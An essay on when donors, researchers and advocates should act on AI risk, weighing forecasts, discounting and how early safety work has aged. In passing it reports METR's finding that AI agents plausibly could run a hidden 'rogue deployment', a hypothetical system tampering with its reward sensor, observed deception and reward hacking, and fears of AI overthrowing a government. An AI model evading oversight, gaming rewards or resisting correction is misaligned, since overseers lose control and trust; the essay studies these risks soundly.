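# Acting Early or Waiting on AI Risk: The Timing of Funding, Research and Advocacy

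## The choice between acting now and acting later

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide when to act as well as what to do. Much of the work that might help, such as training researchers or passing laws, takes years to have an effect, and nobody knows how many years remain before AI systems become powerful enough for that work to matter. Donors, researchers and advocates have disagreed about timing for more than a decade.

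A donor with 10 million dollars in December 2026 can give it this year to existing research groups and policy organisations, or invest it until 2030. By then she will probably have somewhat more money, and she will have four more years of evidence about which of those groups did good work. If the most important decisions are made before 2030, though, her gift will come too late to influence them. If they are made in the 2040s, a gift this year may well go to the wrong problem.

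A donor acts early by giving now and accepting that many recipients have short track records. A researcher acts early by working on a safety problem with today's systems, which may or may not resemble the dangerous ones, instead of first acquiring skills or waiting for systems better suited to testing. An advocate acts early by pressing for a law before most voters care about the subject and before the companies it would bind have organised against it.

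The right answer can differ among funders, researchers and advocates because they have different resources. A donor who waits still has the money, and usually more of it. A researcher can't save her time for later. If she does no safety work in 2027, she spends the year on something else, perhaps on training that makes her more useful in 2029. An advocate depends on other people's attention and goodwill, which shift whether or not she does anything, so she can face more pressure to act soon than a donor with invested money. In October 2025 two writers on AI policy, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, urged safety advocates to strike a deal with the AI industry at once, because industry money was entering elections and worries about children and jobs would soon crowd out their own. Shakeel Hashim replied, in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, that they had overstated the threat and that advocates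 were in a strong negotiating position, though he agreed that it was worth trying to get something into law soon.

### The risks and the basic terms

Three risks come up throughout the dispute. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Such a small unauthorised operation would be far short of a takeover.

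Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Anthropic at first judged one class of its models so disruptive that it let only a handful of organisations use them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released a public version less than three months later, with safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology.

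Concentration of power means that a government, a company or a small group uses AI to gain control that nobody else can later take away. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the Open Philanthropy Project (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), counted this as a form of misuse in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and thought its effects on the world could be permanent.

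*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress, or by being able to take over if its goals conflict with ours. A person's *AI timelines* are the probabilities they assign to transformative AI arriving in different years. Someone who says "20% by 2029, 50% by 2035" has stated part of a timeline, and a donor may care more about the 20% than the 50%.

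*Neglectedness* is how little money and labour a problem gets relative to how much would be useful. A grant tends to achieve more when the problem is neglected, so a donor who expects many others to be funding it by 2030 has a reason to give before they do. *Field-building* is recruiting, training and organising the people and institutions that will do the later work.

The *discount rate* is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed, here mainly because a catastrophe or some other event may make the work useless. Suppose, for illustration, that the donor's 10 million dollars earns 5% a year after inflation, growing to about 12.2 million by December 2030, and that each year carries a 10% chance of an event after which her money can no longer help. The chance of avoiding such an event for four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the expected value of waiting is about 8 million,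 and she should give now. If the yearly chance is 2%, the expected value is about 11.2 million, and she should wait. The two options have equal expected value when the yearly chance is just under 5%. This calculation leaves out anything she might learn in the meantime and any change in what a dollar buys.

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The donor cannot take back a gift, but she can give away invested money in any later year. The value of this option depends on whether she will learn anything useful in time, and there is some reason to doubt that she will. Campos and Schiff observe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the dangers may only appear in the future, which limits the feedback anyone can get on which strategies work.

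Finally, people who say that battle lines have been drawn mean *hardened positions*: firms, parties and funders have publicly taken opposing positions and would lose something by changing them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Some of the people an advocate would like to persuade have therefore already answered in public, though this does not prove that their positions have hardened.

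### From the 2000s to Karnofsky's bet

Organised work on AI risk began before the technology that made it famous existed. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations in the area, was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of general AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005, with funding from a few private donors.

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 82% of 123 respondents said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never come. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint that result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked about 550 people when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among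 all respondents and 2050 among the most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom cautioned that such predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had seen these figures, argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) for building up the movement first and leaving most research on specific risks for later.

Karnofsky was slow to take up AI risk. He first met people worried about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and in 2012 he wrote a long critique of MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he says he had doubts largely because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the worry, and he supposed that the experts had good counterarguments they had not bothered to publish.

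After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people in machine learning and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then drew wide attention, and the published criticisms struck him as weak. A conference in early 2015 settled the point for him. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and hoped to recognise such a cause faster next time.

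Karnofsky did get better information by waiting, but much of it came from people who had acted earlier, by writing the book and organizing the conference. In 2015, he also worried that whatever had convinced him had convinced other funders too, so the cause might no longer be neglected.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) based his argument on a probability of 10% or more that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He considered the estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He had looked at expert surveys but thought them mostly off-the-cuff, and gave more weight to long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt,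 who were trying to list the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list was not clearly long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted that the three were friends of his, that they were early in their careers, and that he could not expect undocumented conversations to convince readers.

Karnofsky considered a 10% chance over 20 years urgent because philanthropy is slow. Many of its past successes took a very long time to produce results, especially where donors had supported the gradual growth of organisations and research fields, so 20 years is soon by philanthropic standards. If he had thought the chance within that period negligible, he would still have funded work on AI, but at a lower priority.

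Karnofsky added that the problem was neglected. A few organisations worked on it, but they had little overlap with mainstream AI research, and the one private funder of comparable size he knew of, Elon Musk, was now focused on OpenAI. The bet required a large commitment, mainly of senior staff time. Karnofsky was not sure he would find big grants to make that year, but he wanted to be ready when they appeared.

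His main reservation had long been that nobody might be able to do useful work so far ahead. He had put significant weight on the argument that transformative AI would use methods so different from current ones that technical research done now would almost certainly be irrelevant. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, its methods would be less different from current ones, and early work mattered most in that case. Second, he had talked with researchers about open problems and come to think that many deserved work whatever the timeline.

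One of his examples was a system that learns to maximise a reward signal and, once capable enough, tampers with the sensor that reports the reward. Such a system could pass every test and then misbehave in use. He argued that even if the technical results became outdated, work on concrete problems would attract and train the people needed later. Events have supported him on the narrow point about methods, since deep learning, the approach his advisers were discussing in 2016, still underlies the leading systems ten years later.

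Others thought it was too early to act. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky found no systematic argument behind the comparison, though he granted that some forms of advanced AI might be centuries away. He also had many reservations of his own: transformative AI might be more than 100 years off, AI companies might do the safety work unprompted, catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent, and publicity might provoke premature regulation.

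The predicted dates then moved closer, though not by much at first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that the forecast on the website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041, and that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

### AI in December 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research, after about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and roughly estimated that 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence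 METR found most useful, so outsiders must take more on trust than METR would like. People still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. On 9 November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that, in testing before release, the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

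Half of Karnofsky's 20 years have passed. One of his tests for transformative AI was a system that could do, unaided, everything a human scientist does to develop a technology of historic importance. What METR describes at Anthropic falls short of that, but the gap is much smaller than it was in 2016. This also changes what counts as acting early. A doctoral programme founded in 2016 could have been producing experienced researchers by now, but one founded in 2027 will produce its first graduates after OpenAI's target date.

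### The case on each side

The case for acting early starts with lead times. Researchers need years to become good, institutions need years to earn trust, and legislatures rarely move quickly, so work on anything needed by 2029 has to begin now. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Forecasters have lately underestimated the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Acting too early would also do less harm than waiting too long. If the donor gives now and transformative AI takes until 2045, some of the research she paid for will be out of date, but the people and organisations she supported will have had nearly two decades to grow. If she waits and it arrives in 2029, her 12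 million dollars can do almost nothing. The advocate who waits may find in 2030 that the companies and politicians she needs committed themselves years before.

The first argument for waiting is that it can be reversed. A donor who plans to invest her 10 million until 2030 can still give it all in 2027 if the evidence turns alarming, whereas a donor who gives it all this month will have nothing left to respond with. The work she could fund today is also likely to be worse than what she could fund later. Few people in 2016 could have designed a good test for the AI agents of 2026, and there is no strong reason to think that people in 2026 can foresee the systems of 2030 much more clearly. If AI is speeding up AI research, it should speed up safety research too, so a dollar may buy several times as much of it in 2029. Other donors will probably respond to the same alarming news, so some of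 the projects that seem short of money today would be funded without her. An advocate who moves too soon can win a law aimed at the wrong danger, or alienate researchers whose help she will need. The case for urgency also rests on a few months of measurements at one company, and the public cannot see most of the supporting evidence.

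## Estimating how much time is left

How much the donor should change her plans after a few months of measurements at one company depends on what she believed before and how firmly. She needs a probability for each period in which transformative AI might arrive, not just a single forecast date, so that she can work out how likely a given project is to finish in time.

Toby Ord argues for planning this way in Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years away. One reason he gives for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that most of the others are wrong. Another is that many of these people have wide distributions themselves, even if the public associates them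 with a single year.

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. The essay gives Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Although 2028 was the most likely single year, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. Ord thinks that people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, so they would miss the 10% chance of arrival within one year and the 10% chance of a wait longer than 25.

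The two men are forecasting slightly different events. Ord is forecasting transformative AI, which might come after AI that matches the best experts. This difference probably explains only part of the eight-year gap between their medians.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

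| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people share a model and a workplace, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Lifland writes in the full update that he moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same with an earlier model and was glad he did.

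On 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the group published much shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, essentially the milestone in the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord used, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

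The forecasters inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They then projected the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

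Other people also became more worried that month. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two and sees a risk that out-of-control AI systems will try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

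The donor shouldn't count these as separate confirmations, since METR's report strongly influenced the new forecasts and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind that report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had since released richer data about its own models, and that this data showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that real work is far messier than the tests behind the forecasts of short timelines. He found that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability in actual use inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

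However, people who expected slow progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. In August 2025, Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Most of these errors concern mathematics, coding tests and revenue, so Todd and Naam could both be right.

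The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it was November 2027. The median moved by about two years in eight months and could move again. It seems reasonable to give the November forecasts a lot of weight while keeping most of Ord's long tail.

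### A project that takes five years

Ord uses the example of a book. Its author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait another year or more for readers to act on it, which takes about five years. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. If the book is worthless in that case and has its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with no deadline. Ord used to think there was no time for another book, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

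Kokotajlo's distribution from the same essay gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Its median is 2030, so the chance of arrival passes one half before the five years end in March 2031. Under this distribution, the same book keeps slightly less than half its value.

The middle of the range in the November forecasts is a 50% chance of arrival before 2028. For illustration, we assume a 25% chance of arrival in each later year if it has not happened yet. The chance that a project ending in late December 2031 finishes before arrival is then 0.5 × 0.75⁴, or about 16%.

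Shorter projects lose value too, so the useful comparison is between a five-year project and whatever else the same person could do. The table below uses a one-year alternative. Ord does not give a figure for the first year, but a 10% chance over three years suggests about 3%.

| Forecast | One-year project keeps | Five-year project keeps | How many times as good the five-year project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
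| Ord, March 2026 | about 97% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 90% | just under 50% | 1.9 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 |
| Equal weight on Ord and November | 74% | 48% | 1.5 |

Under Ord's forecast, a researcher choosing between writing a book and running a year of experiments should write the book if it would do at least a quarter more good. Under the November forecast, the book would have to do more than three times as much good. If she gives the two forecasts equal weight, it needs to do only about one and a half times as much, because most of the expected value of both projects comes from the cases in which AI arrives late. Ord remarks that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if a project whose benefits are 5 to 10 years away looked best before anyone considered timelines, it would remain best about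 half the time.

The all-or-nothing assumption is crude. A doctoral student publishes papers along the way, so she loses less if interrupted than an author with a half-written book, and some work may still be useful after transformative AI arrives. Early work is also more valuable because few people are working on the problem, which Ord thinks sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

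### When influence runs out

The deadline discussed so far is the arrival of transformative AI, but the real deadline may be earlier. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that planners should care about the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. He gave three examples. In the first, a developer is containing a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align, while competitors are about to build their own and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

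The second and third examples don't require transformative AI. In the second, Kokotajlo imagined people wishing they had built a political movement while opposition was weaker, which is the problem advocates face in 2026.

If influence runs out two years before AI arrives, a five-year project will finish in time only if AI is at least seven years away. On Kokotajlo's March distribution, the project then keeps a little over a third of its value instead of nearly half. On Ord's, it keeps roughly 70% instead of 80%.

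One reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. A falling ball passes the point where a weak net could stop it well before it passes the point where a strong one could. Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the date relative to a group of people and their current influence, and had already allowed that they might lose it gradually over years. The objection is still useful to planners because it means that different people have different deadlines. An outside researcher may lose most of her influence when companies stop giving outsiders access to their strongest models, while a legislature could still act. A donor's deadline depends on whom she funds. Another reader pointed out that people learn as time passes, so their ability to help could rise for a while before it falls.

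Anyone using a forecast has to check which event it describes. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until AI has particular abilities, until it runs its own research, until the point of no return, and until a visible takeover. He thinks humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027 but considers this unlikely.

### Probability and leverage

The best scenario to prepare for depends on both its likelihood and its *leverage*, which is how much a unit of effort would change the outcome if that scenario occurred. A donor who thinks advanced AI is twice as likely to arrive in the 2040s as before 2030 should still prepare for the earlier date if her money would do three times as much good in that case.

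Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built two simple models of this choice at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared "soon", meaning human-level AI within 20 years, with "later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it. One more unit of work is then worth about 1/r, where r is everything that people will have spent by the time they need the solution. If AI comes soon, r is small and each unit counts for more. His first model multiplies three ratios:

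value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of the scenario and n is how relevant today's work would be to it. Relevance matters because the shape of a distant threat is hard to see, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. The median guesses Cotton-Barratt collected from colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

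Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. His second model assumes that work today attracts more work, and that the total grows exponentially until the deadline. It multiplies the probability ratio by the ratio of past work on the two problems, for which the median guess was 3. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither scenario was orders of magnitude better to work on, and slightly favoured more work on the early one.

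The guesses varied widely. Those for the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone moves the first model's answer from about 0.5 to 10. The inputs have also changed since 2015. Early arrival has become much more probable, which strengthens the case for preparing for it, but many more people now work on that preparation, which lowers the value of each additional person.

Two researchers at Forethought have since compared how good the future would be if AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045 and AI did not take over. They assumed no takeover because preventing one achieves more when the world that survives is better. Each researcher multiplied their guesses for the probabilities of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of collective reasoning. The first researcher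 guessed 76%, 97%, 57% and 50% for 2027, which multiply to 0.21, and 80%, 96%, 65% and 55% for 2035, which multiply to 0.27. The second was much more pessimistic, with totals of 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035. Full automation in 2035 therefore leads to a future worth 1.29 times as much as full automation in 2027 by the first researcher's guesses, and 1.54 times as much by the second's.

To estimate the risk of power concentration, the first researcher put the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over every other country at 85% in the 2027 case and 55% in the 2035 case. She put the risk of a coup, given American dominance, at 22% and 10%. For China, she put the chance of a decisive lead at 10% and 30%, with about a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it happened. Adding the two routes gives a risk of about 24% for 2027 and 20% for 2035. She called several of her other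 inputs illegible guesses. In her 2045 column, the four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 she used. Correcting this lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75 but doesn't change the ranking.

On these ratios, aiming at 2027 makes sense only for someone who could cut takeover risk 1.29 to 1.54 times as much in a 2027 scenario as in a 2035 one, before allowing for how likely each date is. The researchers thought that experienced people who could start direct work at once probably met this condition. They advised funders to aim nearer 2035, because if time is short, skilled people are scarcer than money and nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars at short notice. With more time, funders can build up organisations and may be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers. The researchers tentatively suggested 2045 for people trying to improve the future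 in ways other than preventing a takeover.

The advice to experienced workers looks stronger in December 2026 because early arrival has become more probable. It now applies mainly to people who already have the skills and access, since anyone who begins retraining in January will miss a 2027 deadline. The advice to funders has weakened. Suppose a donor gives 30% to arrival by the end of 2028 and 15% to arrival around 2035, and uses a value ratio of 1.5. The two cases are equally worth funding only if her money cuts risk about 1.3 times as much in the later one. It may well do so, but the higher probability of early arrival more than cancels the later case's advantage in value.

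A donor with 10 million dollars also doesn't face the difficulty of spending tens of billions, since existing groups could probably absorb 10 million within a year. Money can already buy some AI research labour. Mother Jones reported that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. A small donor therefore has less reason than a very large one to concentrate on 2035, though how fast either should spend is a separate calculation.

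### Common errors

Planning for a single year is a tempting mistake because a plan with one date is easier to write. In Kokotajlo's March distribution, the next presidential term was the most likely period, at 35%. An advocate who prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period. Ord expects government ministers to make a worse version of this mistake by choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

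Other people treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Ord replies that the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only hurried and blunt responses remain. That is a little too strong, because METR's report changed people's forecasts while there was still time to act on them. But the chance of arrival in 2027 still ranged from modest to better than even across those forecasts, so anyone who wanted certainty in October still does not have it.

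People who already work on AI risk are more prone to plan only for the earliest date. Ord suspects that some of them have gone beyond hedging against early arrival, and planning this way can also damage their credibility if the date passes uneventfully. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, different companies may lead the field, and public opinion about AI may have changed completely. A plan that depends on knowing the right people at today's leading companies could be of little use by then.

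Mowshowitz says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback should the crucial events come later. Few single projects could pass both tests. A doctoral programme takes too long, and an emergency campaign for a pause in 2027 may have no fallback. The tests make more sense for a set of projects, and Cotton-Barratt had already suggested separate efforts for the early and late cases. The donor could give part of her 10 million to a group that will finish its work in 2027 and part to one that trains researchers for the 2030s, and accept that one of the grants may prove badly timed.

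## Sorting work by when it is worth most

Whether a grant is well timed depends on the kind of work it funds as well as on when AI arrives. In a 2014 essay, Ord examined the timing of work on existential risks in general, meaning threats of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He found one reason to delay work and four to start it early.

### Ord's five effects

The reason for delay is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far ahead which work will matter. Ord imagines a woman who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could not have known this when she started, but she could have waited to find out. Other things being equal, an hour of work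 against a risk is therefore worth more when the risk is closer.

Some work, however, affects every year after it. Course setting redirects other people's efforts. If a community is training specialists for one risk when it needs generalists, noticing sooner means fewer years of misdirected training. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that are easy to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Making these gains early leaves more time to use them. Growth is work that produces more workers or money. Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well lead to a hundred hours of later work, though he expected growth to level off once the people easiest to persuade had joined. He also warned that a movement growing too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

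Ord's other reason to start early is serial depth, which means that some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many builders there are, and deep research may work the same way. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others. He could not say how many years ahead such research has to begin, and the business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most.

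Ord guessed that specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. He called both figures "quite plausible" but offered no data for them. If they share a baseline, which is unclear from the essay, an hour of early movement-building would be worth a hundred hours of premature research.

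He made exceptions for some early technical research because of its effect on later work. People may need it to find out whether a risk is real and which part of the risk to study. It can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and make the subject more concrete, since a movement is hard to keep going if its subject stays abstract for long.

Readers of the Global Priorities Project version of the essay pressed him to allow more. One argued that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it, and that people learn things by trying something concrete that they can't learn by planning. A movement may also disband before the better time comes. Two others disagreed about whether early workers gain by doing a larger share of the total. That depends on whether early work draws in more later work, and Cotton-Barratt's two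 models differ on this point.

When surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, Ord recommended about a decade weighted towards course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more of the specific research to follow. That decade ended in 2024. His median for transformative AI is now 12 years away and the November forecasts put it much sooner, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait and growth has less time to work. If an hour of movement-building took ten years to grow into his hundred hours at a steady percentage rate, it would have become about six hours after four years and two and a half after two.

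### Four questions about a piece of work

Ord's analysis is easiest to apply to one piece of work at a time. The first step is to judge how specific the work is by asking in how many plausible futures anyone would use the result. Money and skilled people are useful in most of them. A fix for one model's tendency to flatter its users is useful only while people run similar models, so it should wait unless there is another reason to hurry.

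The next question is whether the work compounds, and for how long. A training programme compounds if its graduates train others, but this takes several years.

When work should start also depends on how many of its steps have to happen in order. A method that needs four rounds of experiments, one after another at six months a round, takes two years however much money a donor adds. If a company will need that method by the end of 2028, work on it has to begin by the end of 2026.

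Finally, estimate the chance that other people or AI systems will do the work before anyone needs it, and reduce its value accordingly.

The answers can conflict. Research on controlling a superintelligence is specific to a system nobody has seen, which is a reason to wait, but it may also need many steps in sequence, which is a reason to start early. A reasonable compromise is to begin with the steps that every version of the problem shares, such as working out how to tell whether a proposed solution works.

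### How early work has aged

In 2016 researchers from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda on accidents in AI systems. Sodhani (2018) lists its five problems, which the agenda illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot should avoid damaging side effects, explore safely, and cope with surroundings unlike those it trained in. It should not get a high score without doing the job (reward hacking). People also need a way to supervise it when they cannot check everything it does (scalable oversight).

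At least two of these problems are still prominent in work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI told a meeting of over 300 researchers that current systems showed deception and reward hacking. Scalable oversight has its own heading in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a postdoctoral researcher's classification of work in the field. The definitions have held up less well, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases and found that existing frameworks did not adequately address some aspects of those cases.

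There is clearer evidence that people still work on these problems than that they use the answers proposed in 2016. Systems that learn by trial and error would have gamed their tests whether or not anyone had listed the problem ten years earlier. The agenda may have mattered more through the people it involved. According to the Synthesis AI company blog, Dario Amodei and John Schulman, who co-wrote it, became some of the most influential people in AI, and two other co-authors, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, still lead major safety efforts. They were already able researchers, so their careers are weak evidence that the agenda itself made a difference.

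The link between early research and later use is clearer for learning from human feedback. People compare a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. Researchers tried this in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and companies later used it to train chatbots. The technique also made those chatbots more useful and easier to sell, which makes its value for safety harder to judge.

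Several proposals from 2018 tried to extend human judgement to work that people cannot easily check. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue and a person has to judge only a small disputed point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, still treats these proposals as a starting point, but argues that none can yet combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. People have been building on this work for eight years without finishing it, which is some evidence that serial depth in safety research can exceed the couple of years in Ord's business examples.

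The mathematical research that MIRI did before 2017 is harder to evaluate. Its "agent foundations" team studied how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), an employee gives the personal view that many of the team's ideas have become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. An employee has an interest in saying so, but there are other signs of the work's influence. MIRI researchers helped define the problem of corrigibility, which is how to build an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts six research agendas relevant to corrigibility and 24 relevant to the problem of specifying human values. MIRI said in a later strategy update that it gave agent foundations only smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022.

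MIRI's clearest loss came from a different programme, which it began in 2017. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, was most excited about the search for a basis for controllable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares judged that this project had largely failed, though he was uncertain why.

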